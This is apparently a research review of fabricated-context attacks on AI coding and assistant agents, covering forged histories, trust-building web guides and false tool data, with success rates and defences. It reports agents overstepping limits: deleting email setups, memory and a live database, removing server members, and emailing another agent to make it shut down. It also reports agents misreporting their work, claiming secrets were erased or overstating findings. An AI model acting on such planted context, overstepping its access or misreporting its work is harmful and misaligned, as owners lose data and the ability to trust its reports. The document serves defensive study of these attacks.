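LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

Data injection works when the model responds as if A were part of the trusted data:

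LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

The researchers demonstrated data injection on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a software project's maintainer. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the command in it. In another, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was sound. The description of the change contained a false record showing that the agent had already fetched the code and found it harmless. The agent merged the malicious code without opening it.

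All three agents asked the user for approval first, as they do by default. But the reasoning they displayed was based on the false record, so a user who relied on it would probably have approved. Checking outside the conversation would have exposed both falsehoods, because GitHub, which hosted the projects, records the real author of every comment, and the software running the agent can log which tools it has actually called.

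In tests on six models, false records succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in JSON data and 33% to 100% of the time in web-page data. When the researchers tested recent defences for agents, instruction injection succeeded less than 1% of the time, while data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time. They assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its data.

### What signed or server-held history can fix

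Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for altered logs. The service can keep its own copy of the conversation instead of relying on the client's, although storing every user's history is expensive. Alternatively, it can sign the history. In a simple version, the service computes a code from the text and a secret key, and sends the code to the client along with the text. When the client sends the history back, the service recomputes the code. If anyone has changed a word, the two codes don't match and the service can reject the request.

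Either remedy prevents a client from inventing an assistant turn or rewriting an old tool result. Figueroa and Eddings recommend signatures for session files too. The key must be kept out of the attacker's reach, or they can edit the file and compute a new signature. The signature also has to cover the whole sequence of messages. If the service signs each message separately, an attacker can remove a refusal and the rest of the conversation will still look valid. Neither remedy works against people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because they control all the software around it. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into such models.

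A valid signature shows where a text came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. In a Sleeper Attack, the agent saves the false fact through its normal procedure, so the entry would have a valid signature. The misleading GitHub comment would too, because it is exactly what the tool returned. The server records that the text arrived inside a single comment, but the model can still misread it as two.

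An attacker who can no longer forge turns can put the same story in an ordinary message. In *ContextualJailbreak*, this was less effective than forging turns but much more effective than asking directly. So signing turns would probably make some of these attacks less successful without stopping them.

In the online shop, the attacker forged no turns. A signed log would prove that someone using the engineer's account claimed there was approval, but not that the approval existed.

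## Do earlier help and stated reasons make agents comply?

The attacker in the online shop first gave the agent useful jobs, then gave it a reason for the deletion. Both may make an agent more likely to comply, but an experiment has to vary them separately to show how much each contributes. STAC compared a history of harmless steps with a single request and found that the history helps the attacker, but it did not show whether the agent had come to rely on the person behind those steps. Other researchers have varied the amount of earlier help, the kind of reason, and where the reason appears in the context.

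### A website that helps first

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call Earn-then-Exploit. A company gives its coding agent an ordinary task. The agent searches the web for instructions and finds a guide on a site the attacker controls. The first five pages are correct. Each has the agent do something it can check itself, such as installing a connector or testing a connection, and the check passes. The sixth page presents a harmful action as the next step of the same job.

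In one case, the agent uses the site's connector to link an order system to a message service, and all the order events arrive. The agent then follows an instruction on the last page to load an extra package of rules, which runs the attacker's code in the path that carries the company's orders. It restarts the jobs and reports that everything is done.

The researchers built 56 simulated company systems by combining eight kinds of work, such as accounts, backups and staff records, with seven kinds of harm, including irreversible deletion. In every case the agent could finish its task without the harmful action, and the company's instructions never mentioned the site. An attack counted as successful only if the server recorded the harmful change, regardless of whether the agent claimed to have complied. The attacker had no access to the company's systems, but needed to know the workflow, what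 the agent would search for, and which optional features the company's software had.

The attack succeeded in 85.7% of cases on Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% on ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% on QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus, an average of 71.4%. When the site gave only correct help, no agent took the harmful action.

Each case allowed up to two attempts and counted as a success if either attempt worked. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate for a single attempt lies between about 48% and 71%. It would be about 48% if each agent was equally vulnerable in every case, and about 71% if a case that succeeded once would always succeed.

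The paper also breaks the results down by type of harm, but its figures contradict each other. According to the totals, all three agents sent unauthorized letters or notices to outsiders in all eight cases of that kind, but according to the results for individual agents, ZCode resisted in almost every case. The breakdown is therefore unusable, and the study gives no reliable success rate for deletion alone.

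The attack on ZCode succeeded in 25.0% of cases with the older GLM-5.1, a lower rate than with the newer model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GLM-5.1 doing more of its own checks and rejecting suspicious actions more often.

They also put harmless versions of the guides, containing only correct help, on the public web. Using Bing, ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash found the right guide in 46 of the 56 cases and followed it in 43. The test shows that an agent will often find and use a stranger's instructions, but it did not measure how often the complete attack would work there.

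### How much does the help add?

On two of the agents, the researchers varied the number of correct steps before the harmful page. They did the same with two existing injection methods, EIA and EVA. EIA writes an instruction to match the page around it, while EVA keeps rewriting its instruction in response to the agent's behaviour.

| Harmful page | Codex, no help | Codex, five helpful steps | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five helpful steps |
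|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Earn-then-Exploit's lead over older methods in the main test came partly from the earlier help, because the older methods were tested without it. When Earn-then-Exploit was also run without help, it was barely ahead of EIA on Codex. Each figure is based on 56 cases, so the margin of error can reach 13 points either way.

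The effect of five helpful steps also differed between the two agents. On ZCode, they added 27 to 30 points whichever harmful page followed. On Codex, they added 61 points to Earn-then-Exploit, whose last page continues the guide, but only 9 to EIA and 18 to EVA.

### Removing one cue at a time

The full attack combines five cues: policy wording, a shorter path to the goal, a threatened loss, urgency and an official appearance. Xu and colleagues removed each cue in turn and kept everything else the same, including the earlier help.

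| Version of the attack | Codex | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| All five cues | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| No policy wording | 12.5% | 41% |
| No shorter path | 27% | 54% |
| No threatened loss | 18% | 43% |
| No urgency | 21% | 48% |
| No official appearance | 29% | 43% |

Removing any one cue lowered the attack's success rate on both agents. Removing the policy wording caused the largest drop, but most of the differences between cues are within the margin of error, so the ranking is uncertain. The drops also don't measure each cue's share of the effect, since on Codex they add up to more than 300 points.

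On Codex, the attack had a high success rate only when it combined five correct steps of earlier help with the full set of stated reasons (cues). Removing one cue lowered success about as much as removing all the help.

### Four explanations for the effect of help

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of earlier help as trust-like behaviour, and acknowledge that they haven't established what happens inside the model. At least four mechanisms could produce it:

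| Explanation | Why five helpful pages would raise success |
|---|---|
| Reliance on the source | The site's advice has passed every check, so the agent examines its next instruction less carefully |
| Consistency | The agent has already followed the site five times and carries on |
| Longer context | More text stands between the agent's next step and its original instructions |
| Better fit | The earlier steps leave the work in a state where the harmful action looks like the natural next step |

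Replacing the helpful pages with unhelpful ones of the same length would be an easy way to test whether the longer context explains the result, but the researchers report no such control. Their other results make it unlikely that length is the whole explanation. On Codex, with five helpful pages always in the context, success ranged from 12.5% to 85.7% depending on what followed them.

An older experiment comes closer to controlling for length. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) studied ReAct agents, which write a short "thought" before each action. They hid a harmful instruction in a tool result, either alone or after a harmless request such as a calculation or a currency conversion. Across four models from 2023 and 2024, the harmful instruction succeeded 41.9% of the time alone and 76.4% after a harmless request.

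When the harmless request needed a tool the agent didn't have, attack success averaged only 47.0%. The injected text was about the same length, so length explains little of the gain. The harmless request helped the attack mainly when the agent could carry it out.

These percentages exclude runs with unusable output, which were more common when the harmful instruction stood alone. If those runs count as failures, the success rate is about 27% for the harmful instruction alone, about 69% with a harmless request the agent can carry out, and about 34% with one it can't.

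The researchers named the attack after the foot-in-the-door technique, which relies on people staying consistent with what they have already done. They also tried placing the harmless request after the harmful one and asking the agent to do it last, so that the agent had no earlier favour to be consistent with. When the harmless request was a calculation, the attack still succeeded about 64% of the time on average, compared with 82% in the usual order. More than half of the gain therefore came from bundling the two requests, whichever came first, and an earlier action can't be the main explanation for that part.

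There is better evidence that agents stick to a written plan. When Nakash and colleagues inserted a thought in which the agent planned to carry out both requests, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 93.0% when the thought mentioned only the harmless request. Once the context contained a plan to follow the attacker's text, these agents seldom departed from it, even though they hadn't written it. An attacker could use this directly only by forging the agent's output.

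The foot-in-the-door experiment also suggests that harmless requests can raise compliance even when the agent hasn't come to rely on a helpful source and the harmful action fits the user's task no better. The agent had no use for the calculation, so the attacker's text hadn't helped it, and the calculation didn't make the harmful action more relevant to the task. Both reliance and fit may still explain the results in Earn-then-Exploit, where the help was real and the last page continued the work.

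### Can researchers change a model's trust directly?

In Earn-then-Exploit, the same website gave the help and made the harmful request, so the results can't distinguish the agent's reliance on that site from a general tendency to continue what it was doing. A further test could have a different site make the request. If the attack then succeeded less often, that would be evidence that the agent relied on the particular site.

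Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, instead changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They define trust as willingness to act on a claim the model can't verify. Each of their 2,000 example conversations has two possible replies, one that relies on the user's claim and one that completes the request without relying on it. Both replies are helpful, so distrust here doesn't mean refusal.

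From 1,800 of these examples, the researchers learned a direction for each layer of the model that separates the two kinds of reply. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α v_ℓ

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ, v_ℓ for the learned direction and α for the strength of the change. A positive α makes the model rely more on claims, and a negative α less. The model's weights and the text it starts from stay the same, so a longer context, earlier actions or a better fit can't explain the difference between a steered and an unsteered model.

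Steering worked in both directions on all six open-weight models tested. Steering user messages and tool outputs together also changed what the models did as agents. With α at −2, the success rate of injected instructions against Qwen3.5-27B fell from 33.6% to 7.1%. On requests to carry out harmful tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. Raising trust increased harmful behaviour in most models, though less so for injected instructions.

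Two results suggest that the steering changes how much agents rely on other people's text, not just how cautious they are in general. Lowering trust in user messages alone didn't change how often injections in tool outputs succeeded. In another test, raising trust made agents leak more documents when an outsider asked for them, but it didn't increase blackmail, which nobody had asked for.

Stronger steering also made the models less useful. At a steering strength of −1, the average score on four capability tests stayed within 2.7 points of normal, and most models did only slightly worse on harmless tasks. At −2, which produced the largest safety gains, performance on harmless tasks fell further, especially for the Olmo models. The learned direction may also capture related tendencies, such as doubt or a habit of agreeing with the user. Lasnier and colleagues found little overlap with known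 directions for refusal and agreement, but they don't claim to have completely isolated trust from related tendencies.

The experiment shows that researchers can raise or lower a model's reliance on claims by changing its activations, but not that helpful web pages have the same effect. A follow-up experiment could measure whether an agent's activations move along this direction as a site gives it more correct advice, and whether that movement predicts compliance with the final request.

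*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attack that builds trust, but its experiment can't show that trust had any effect. In its benchmark of 1,970 episodes, a tool responds plausibly to three test calls, and a checker must then accept or reject a proposed final call. Harmful final calls are paired with similar safe ones. The researchers don't vary the amount of earlier good behaviour or measure compliance without the test calls. In their worked example, two of the three test calls return warnings about mismatched data, so the tool's record is already suspect.

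The benchmark measures how well a checker uses such a record. GPT-5.4 accepted 22% of harmful calls and rejected 80% of safe ones. A trained checker based on Llama 3.1 8B rejected 89% of safe calls when it saw only the final call, but 19% when it also had the record of the test calls. It accepted about 5% of harmful calls in both cases. Earlier behaviour therefore contains useful evidence. However, these results don't rule out any of the four explanations for Earn-then-Exploit.

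### Help that changes the work itself

Of the other explanations for compliance, the hardest to separate from trust is that the later request fits the task better, because useful help changes the state of the work. An agent that has installed a connector has a reason to consider updating it, whoever recommended it. Without the earlier steps, the same update may look irrelevant. STAC's history may also make a later request look more relevant to the task.

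On Codex, earlier help had little effect unless the last page continued the guide, which suggests that fit matters a great deal. But fit doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because on ZCode help raised the success of EIA and EVA almost as much as that of the page written to continue the guide. Reliance on the source or a tendency to carry on would explain the ZCode results better, and the relative importance of these factors may differ between agents.

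An experiment could test fit by giving an agent the half-finished system without the conversation that produced it. The company would tell the agent in a note that a colleague had installed the connector, and the agent would then see the attacker's last page without having visited the site before. If the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, the state of the work would be enough to explain the result, without any trust in the site.

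### The same reason in different places

An attacker may also give the agent a reason to comply without helping it first. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested whether the effect of such a reason depends on where the agent reads it. They wrote 98 cases, each with an unauthorized action and a made-up justification for it. On ten open-weight models, they compared the results of putting identical wording in the user's message and in text belonging to a tool. Five of the models were agent-native, meaning their developers advertise training for tool use as a main feature, and five were general models.

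| Where the action and reason appeared | Agent-native models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User message, no tools available | 24% | 54% |
| User message, tools available | 53% | 78% |
| System message | 50% | 57% |
| Text belonging to a tool | 41% | 42% |

With tools available, both groups complied less often when the text came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference was 12 points for agent-native models and 36 for general ones. The wording was the same, so length and the quality of the reason can't explain the difference. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, complied more often when the text came from a tool.

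Giving the model tools also had a large effect. When the text was in the user's message, Qwen3 Next 80B complied in 16% of cases without tools and 84% with them. The researchers scored the two conditions differently, because without tools they could judge only what the model wrote. Even so, a reason that looks weak in a chat test may be much more effective when the model can act on it.

Syed and Yasaei also conclude that models treat a tool's description as instructions and its output as data. Attacks in descriptions succeeded 53% of the time in agent-native models and 46% in general models, while attacks in outputs succeeded 7% and 17% of the time. But the two sets of attacks were different, and those written for outputs were weaker. When the researchers put the attacks in the user's message instead, those written for outputs succeeded about 26% of the time in agent-native models and 43%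 in general ones, compared with about 60% and 90% for those written for descriptions. Moving attacks from the user's message to tool outputs still reduced their success by a larger proportion than moving them to descriptions, but the channel accounts for only part of the gap between the original figures.

Every attack condition keeps the action and its justification together, so the study measures how much their location matters but not how much the justification adds. It also uses a single exchange, so it doesn't show whether a model that discounts a tool's text at first would still do so after the tool had been useful for an hour.

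### False facts without instructions

A false fact, such as the shop attacker's claim that the migration was finished, can also serve as a reason. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied such falsehoods in a knowledge graph, a database that records how the parts of a software project are connected. The graph had 42 million entries, and the researchers needed only a few false ones.

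In their main test, the researchers invented a function that supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. They then asked nine models whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Each model queried a tool that returned the false entries. In all 269 valid trials, the model accepted that the protection existed. This total includes six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers that were first classed as mixed. The researchers reclassified them because the model had accepted the premise while adding caveats. In a second test, with a false software package, the models accepted the premise in all 270 trials.

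Acceptance depended on how plausible the false entries were. None of the three models tested accepted entries with crude names that suggested hacking. Acceptance was 15–32% when the names were reasonable but there were other warning signs, and 100% when the names followed the project's conventions and mentioned a known security standard. Models accepted visibly insecure code in 0–20% of trials when the graph presented it as an established pattern. They recognized the code as bad practice but didn't check where the record had come from.

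This is a bad sign for the shop's agent, because the claim that a migration is complete contains no dangerous content, so being good at recognizing such content doesn't help a model here.

The 100% figure also depends on the question's format. When the researchers asked three models for an open-ended analysis instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker may therefore get a more favourable answer by asking the agent to confirm one specific point before acting than by asking for a full review.

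For some models, a false fact is more convincing in a tool result than in a user's message. GPT-5.1 always accepted the false entries when a tool returned them, but never when they appeared in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o almost always accepted them in both places. Together with the channel comparison, this suggests that putting text in a tool result can make an order less effective and a factual claim more effective. However, the two studies used different models, and nobody has tested both effects on the same ones.

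None of these tests involved earlier help or a long conversation, so an attacker doesn't always need to build trust before a model accepts a false fact. The models may still have accepted the false record partly because they rely on tool results in general, and partly because it was the only evidence they could reason from. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave models several tools to compare, acceptance fell to between 0% and 25%. But in one follow-up, an agent found no support for the invented function in the project's work records and still kept its conclusion, explaining that not every change is tracked.

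The study measures what a model concludes, not whether it then takes a destructive action. An agent could believe a migration is complete and still ask for approval before deleting the old database.

### What happened when attackers could choose any argument?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate agents built on 13 models. Participants could write whatever they liked in one place the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, coding and computer use, and each harmful action was related to the agent's current task. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. They had only one message, so they couldn't help the agent first and then adapt to its replies.

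About 3.2% of roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many attempts were trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 they did submit, 12.8% succeeded. To succeed in most scenarios, an attempt also had to get the agent to hide the harmful action in its final reply. An attempt could therefore count as a failure even if the agent carried out the action.

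These rates combine every kind of argument the participants tried, from poor first drafts to polished attacks, so they don't measure the effect of adding a reason. They also can't be compared directly with the 25.0% and 37.5% that Earn-then-Exploit achieved without earlier help. Those figures come from different models, and each case had one prepared text and two attempts.

In the competition, some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families, so they can't depend entirely on matching the details of one task. A close match may still help, as it apparently did on Codex, but Dziemian and colleagues left the effect of varying it to future work.

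## What has been seen in deployed agents?

Evidence from outside benchmarks comes from attacks by criminals and states, tests authorized by system owners, and accidents with no attacker. A limited search of 2026 news and incident reports found no malicious case with all four parts of the attack: ordinary requests, a false history, a justification and a destructive action. Such a case may have happened without becoming public. Each part has appeared in at least one real system, and one authorized test came close to combining all four.

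### Attackers who lied to their own agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

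The attackers ran Claude Code inside their own framework, which divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the instances didn't have the context that would have revealed its purpose. Lin and colleagues tested a similar separation in the laboratory.

The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. This story falsely implied that the work was authorized and gave Claude a reason to proceed. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

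GTG-1002 therefore used ordinary-looking requests, a false story and a justification. But each request was a step in the intrusion itself, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the early ones made Claude more willing to carry out the later ones. Claude stole data and created a hidden user account for later access, but Anthropic reports no destructive action such as deleting data.

GTG-1002 also used its own agent to harm third parties, whereas the attacker in the online shop used the victim's agent. GTG-1002 therefore had to break into its victims' systems, and the victims had no control over what its agent was allowed to do.

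Claude often overstated its results to the attackers. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic is the only source for this, and its account includes no prompts, logs or victims' names. The account also doesn't show how often the cover story failed, or whether Claude would have done the same small tasks without it.

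Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes cyber operations in which the attackers also mostly directed their own agents. In one exception, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, GTG-50020, injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then handed over its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The actor went on to attack about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques.

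In this case the deceived system belonged to the victim, as in the shop. But Anthropic describes only injected instructions and stolen credentials, with no earlier help, false history or deletion. It selected its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are.

### Two weeks of tests on live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal assistants. Each had its own virtual machine, memory files that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

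In one test, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account. It asked her, rather than its owner, to confirm the reset, and she did.

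The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

Another researcher used a genuine grievance to pressure Ash, which had published a document naming him and five other researchers without their consent. He rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files, then agreed to leave the chat server. It stayed only because its owner intervened. Ash had told the researcher that the record was gone, although the names were still in the context of its current conversation.

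In a third attack, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner by taking the owner's display name on Discord. In the channel where Ash had already refused this person's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's. In a new private channel, Ash no longer had the record of earlier requests that had protected it, and it accepted the name. It followed instructions to delete its memory, its tool settings and its records of past conversations, and the attacker was able to reassign administrative access.

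In the closest case to a complete fabricated-context attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days on which Ash was supposed to behave in certain ways. On one of these, a supposed security test day, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members with alleged offences, and Ash removed them from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash shared the link and explained the rules as if they were genuine.

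A false project story also worked on another agent, Jarvis. A researcher mentioned the owner by name, claimed that his team needed help and cited an approaching deadline. Jarvis had refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email. But when the researcher asked for the contents of recent emails, it disclosed that number and a bank account number.

| Test | Harmless exchanges first | False history | Reason given | Destructive action |
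|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the secret | Yes | No | Keeping a secret | Yes, email setup wiped |
| Complaint about privacy | No | No, the complaint was true | Repairing a wrong | Partly, memory entries deleted |
| Posing as the owner | No, earlier requests raised suspicion | Only a false identity | None described | Yes, memory and settings deleted |
| Shared constitution | Yes | Yes, invented bans and offences | Enforcing the rules | Partly, members removed |
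| Invented project | Partly, a request to list emails | Yes | A deadline | No, private data disclosed |

The constitution test includes a version of every part of the attack, but its destructive action was mild. A server's owner can invite removed members back, and Shapira and colleagues report only an attempt to shut down the other agent. They don't test whether Ash would have enforced the same list without first helping to write the constitution.

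All four cases with some destructive effect involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so they don't show that the other five agents were equally vulnerable. The researchers wanted to find out whether such failures could happen, so they didn't estimate how often they would. They also didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several people tried and failed to impersonate the owner before someone found that it worked in a new channel.

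Some refusals came after an attacker had already succeeded. The researcher who had used a false story to get the emails from Jarvis told it that the bank account number was wrong and urged it to edit the stored email directly. Jarvis refused repeatedly, even though it had the technical access to make the change.

Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, also rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They reached the right answer by asking for confirmation from the Discord account that the email described as stolen. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given the same confirmation.

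### Akamai's false payment record

A false history can also take the form of a receipt. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, demonstrates this with Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that searches for flights, takes payments and issues bookings. Amit presents Varda as typical of real designs, but the demonstration isn't evidence of an attack on a deployed agent. Amit works for Akamai, a security vendor, and the article promotes an Akamai product meant to detect such attacks.

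Varda's instructions allow it to confirm a booking only if a successful payment is on record. The attacker first acts like an ordinary customer and makes a test booking, which reveals the format of a payment record. In a later exchange, the attacker finds a flight costing $602.24 and uses the chat to enter a fake tool result for a successful payment and a fake assistant message acknowledging it.

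Varda treats both as genuine and issues the booking. The booking service accepts the invented transaction number because it never looks the number up in the payments database.

The ordinary requests helped the attacker gather information, but nothing suggests they also made Varda more willing to comply. The false payment was both the false history and the reason to proceed. The attack resulted in an unpaid ticket, which is not a destructive action.

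Amit doesn't name the model or report how many attempts succeeded. That makes it hard to tell how well the attack would work elsewhere, because models differ widely in how they treat imitated turns, as Chang, Jun and Lee found. But the weakness in the booking service doesn't depend on the model, since anything that got Varda to submit an invented transaction number would have produced a free ticket.

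### A database deleted by accident

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to founder Jer Crane, whose account appears in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted its backups.

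The agent had more access than its task required. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The access token the agent found on the user's machine covered everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to restore it.

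PocketOS was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental businesses lost reservations and some couldn't find the records of customers arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its API.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. This fits the facts, but the model generated the explanation afterwards, so it isn't a reliable record of what caused the deletion.

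Only one of the attack's four parts, the destructive action, was present. If the agent's explanation is right, its own wrong guess had the same effect as a false history. An attacker who could convince a similar agent that a live volume was a disposable test copy wouldn't need to give it any new access. The damage also depended on the token and the missing delay, which would have helped an attacker just as much.

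### Why a real attack could go unrecognized

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The count isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many agents ran without causing damage.

A fabricated-context attack could be included in such a collection by mistake. In the online shop case, investigators would find a valid login, a polite conversation and an agent that had deleted the wrong database. This would look like a misunderstanding about the migration unless the real engineer denied sending the messages.

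GTG-1002 was easier to notice than the attack on the shop, which needs only a few ordinary messages. At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. In the shop's case, the model's provider might have the conversation but couldn't tell whether the migration had finished. The shop could check that, but it might never examine the conversation.

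Attackers may also have had little reason to try this attack. The attackers Anthropic has described mostly wanted secrets, credentials or money, and deleting a database provides none of these directly. Someone who has stolen an engineer's login may also be able to delete the database without the agent's help. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack would work, because few people may have tried it or victims may have mistaken it for an accident.

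## Why can the attack pass checks of origin, goal alignment and suspicion?

After the shop loses its order records, investigators may be unable to tell the attack from a misunderstanding. A check that runs before the deletion has the same difficulty, and often has only the conversation to go on. Developers have built such checks around three questions:

| Check | Question | Evidence needed for a reliable answer |
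|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give it? | The true source of the message, and a record of who may order what |
| Goal alignment | Does the proposed action serve the user's stated task? | The task, the action and the real state of the systems it affects |
| Suspicion | Does the request or the conversation show signs of manipulation? | Signs that are more common in attacks than in honest requests |

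The three questions come from different published defences, though some systems combine them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives a reviewing model the source of each value in a proposed tool call, along with the user's original request. *StepGuard* (2026) comes closer to covering all three questions, with a reviewing prompt that has a model consider what the agent's behaviour is based on, whether it serves a legitimate goal, and whether any step contributes to harm.

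### Origin: the order came from the user's account

One way to check origin is to trace each instruction back to the text it came from. IntentGuard, the system in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025), extracts the instructions the model intends to follow, then searches the context for matching passages. If an instruction matches text from a tool, the system either alerts the user or masks the passage and has the model try again.

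In the shop, this search would find a user message sent from the engineer's account, so the order would pass. The software would establish which channel the order came through, but not who typed it or whether that engineer is allowed to delete a live database.

A genuine, unaltered source can also deliver something harmful. In the Earn-then-Exploit example, the package of rules was exactly what the attacker's site offered, and Xu and colleagues point out that checking its authenticity would not have exposed the unauthorized action.

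In a long conversation, it can even become unclear which channel a piece of text came through. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's software replaces earlier turns with a summary. In all 1,108 automatic replacements they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. Anything the summary repeated from a web page or an invoice then appeared under the user's role.

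This matters for software such as Progent, which uses the user's latest message to list the actions the agent may take. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, an attacker's notice gave a different account number as plain data, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from a summary, its list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the list and 59% with another. The list never allowed that payment when Progent worked from the user's own words.

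Progent normally writes its list once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request because agents with a fixed list completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the list could change.

The summarizing models often marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data. Invoices normally contain account numbers but not orders addressed to an agent.

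### Goal alignment: Task Shield

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a goal-alignment check that requires every instruction and tool call to contribute to something the user asked for. The check isn't designed to recognize harmful content.

A language model first extracts the user's instructions and stores them as a set of tasks, T. It also extracts instructions from the agent's plans, tool calls and tool results. For each of these, e, it gives a score s(e, t) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to each user task t. The shield then adds up the scores:

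S(e) = sum of s(e, t) over all tasks t in T

It treats e as misaligned only if S(e) = 0. In that case it warns the agent, reminds the agent of the user's tasks, and blocks e if e is a tool call.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a website, and the page contains an instruction to send a link to Alice before doing anything else. Sending the link doesn't contribute to the summary, so the shield rejects it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the most effective of the three attacks tested succeeded 47.7% of the time without the shield and 2.1% with it. Under attack, the agent also completed 69.8% of its legitimate tasks with the shield, compared with 50.1% without it. The researchers ran each task once.

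In the shop, the attacker's messages set the tasks: clearing the logs, updating the library, adding the index and deleting the old database. The delete call contributes directly to the last task, so it would score close to 1. Task Shield judges everything else against the user's messages, so it offers no protection against someone using the user's account. Jia and colleagues designed it for instructions hidden in outside material, where the user's messages are a sound standard.

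The false history matters more when the order is less direct. Suppose the attacker only asks the agent to finish cleaning up after the migration. Deleting the old database is part of that job only if the migration is complete. Task Shield uses the conversation so far to judge whether each step contributes to the task. Because that conversation includes the false claim that the migration is complete, the deletion appears to contribute.

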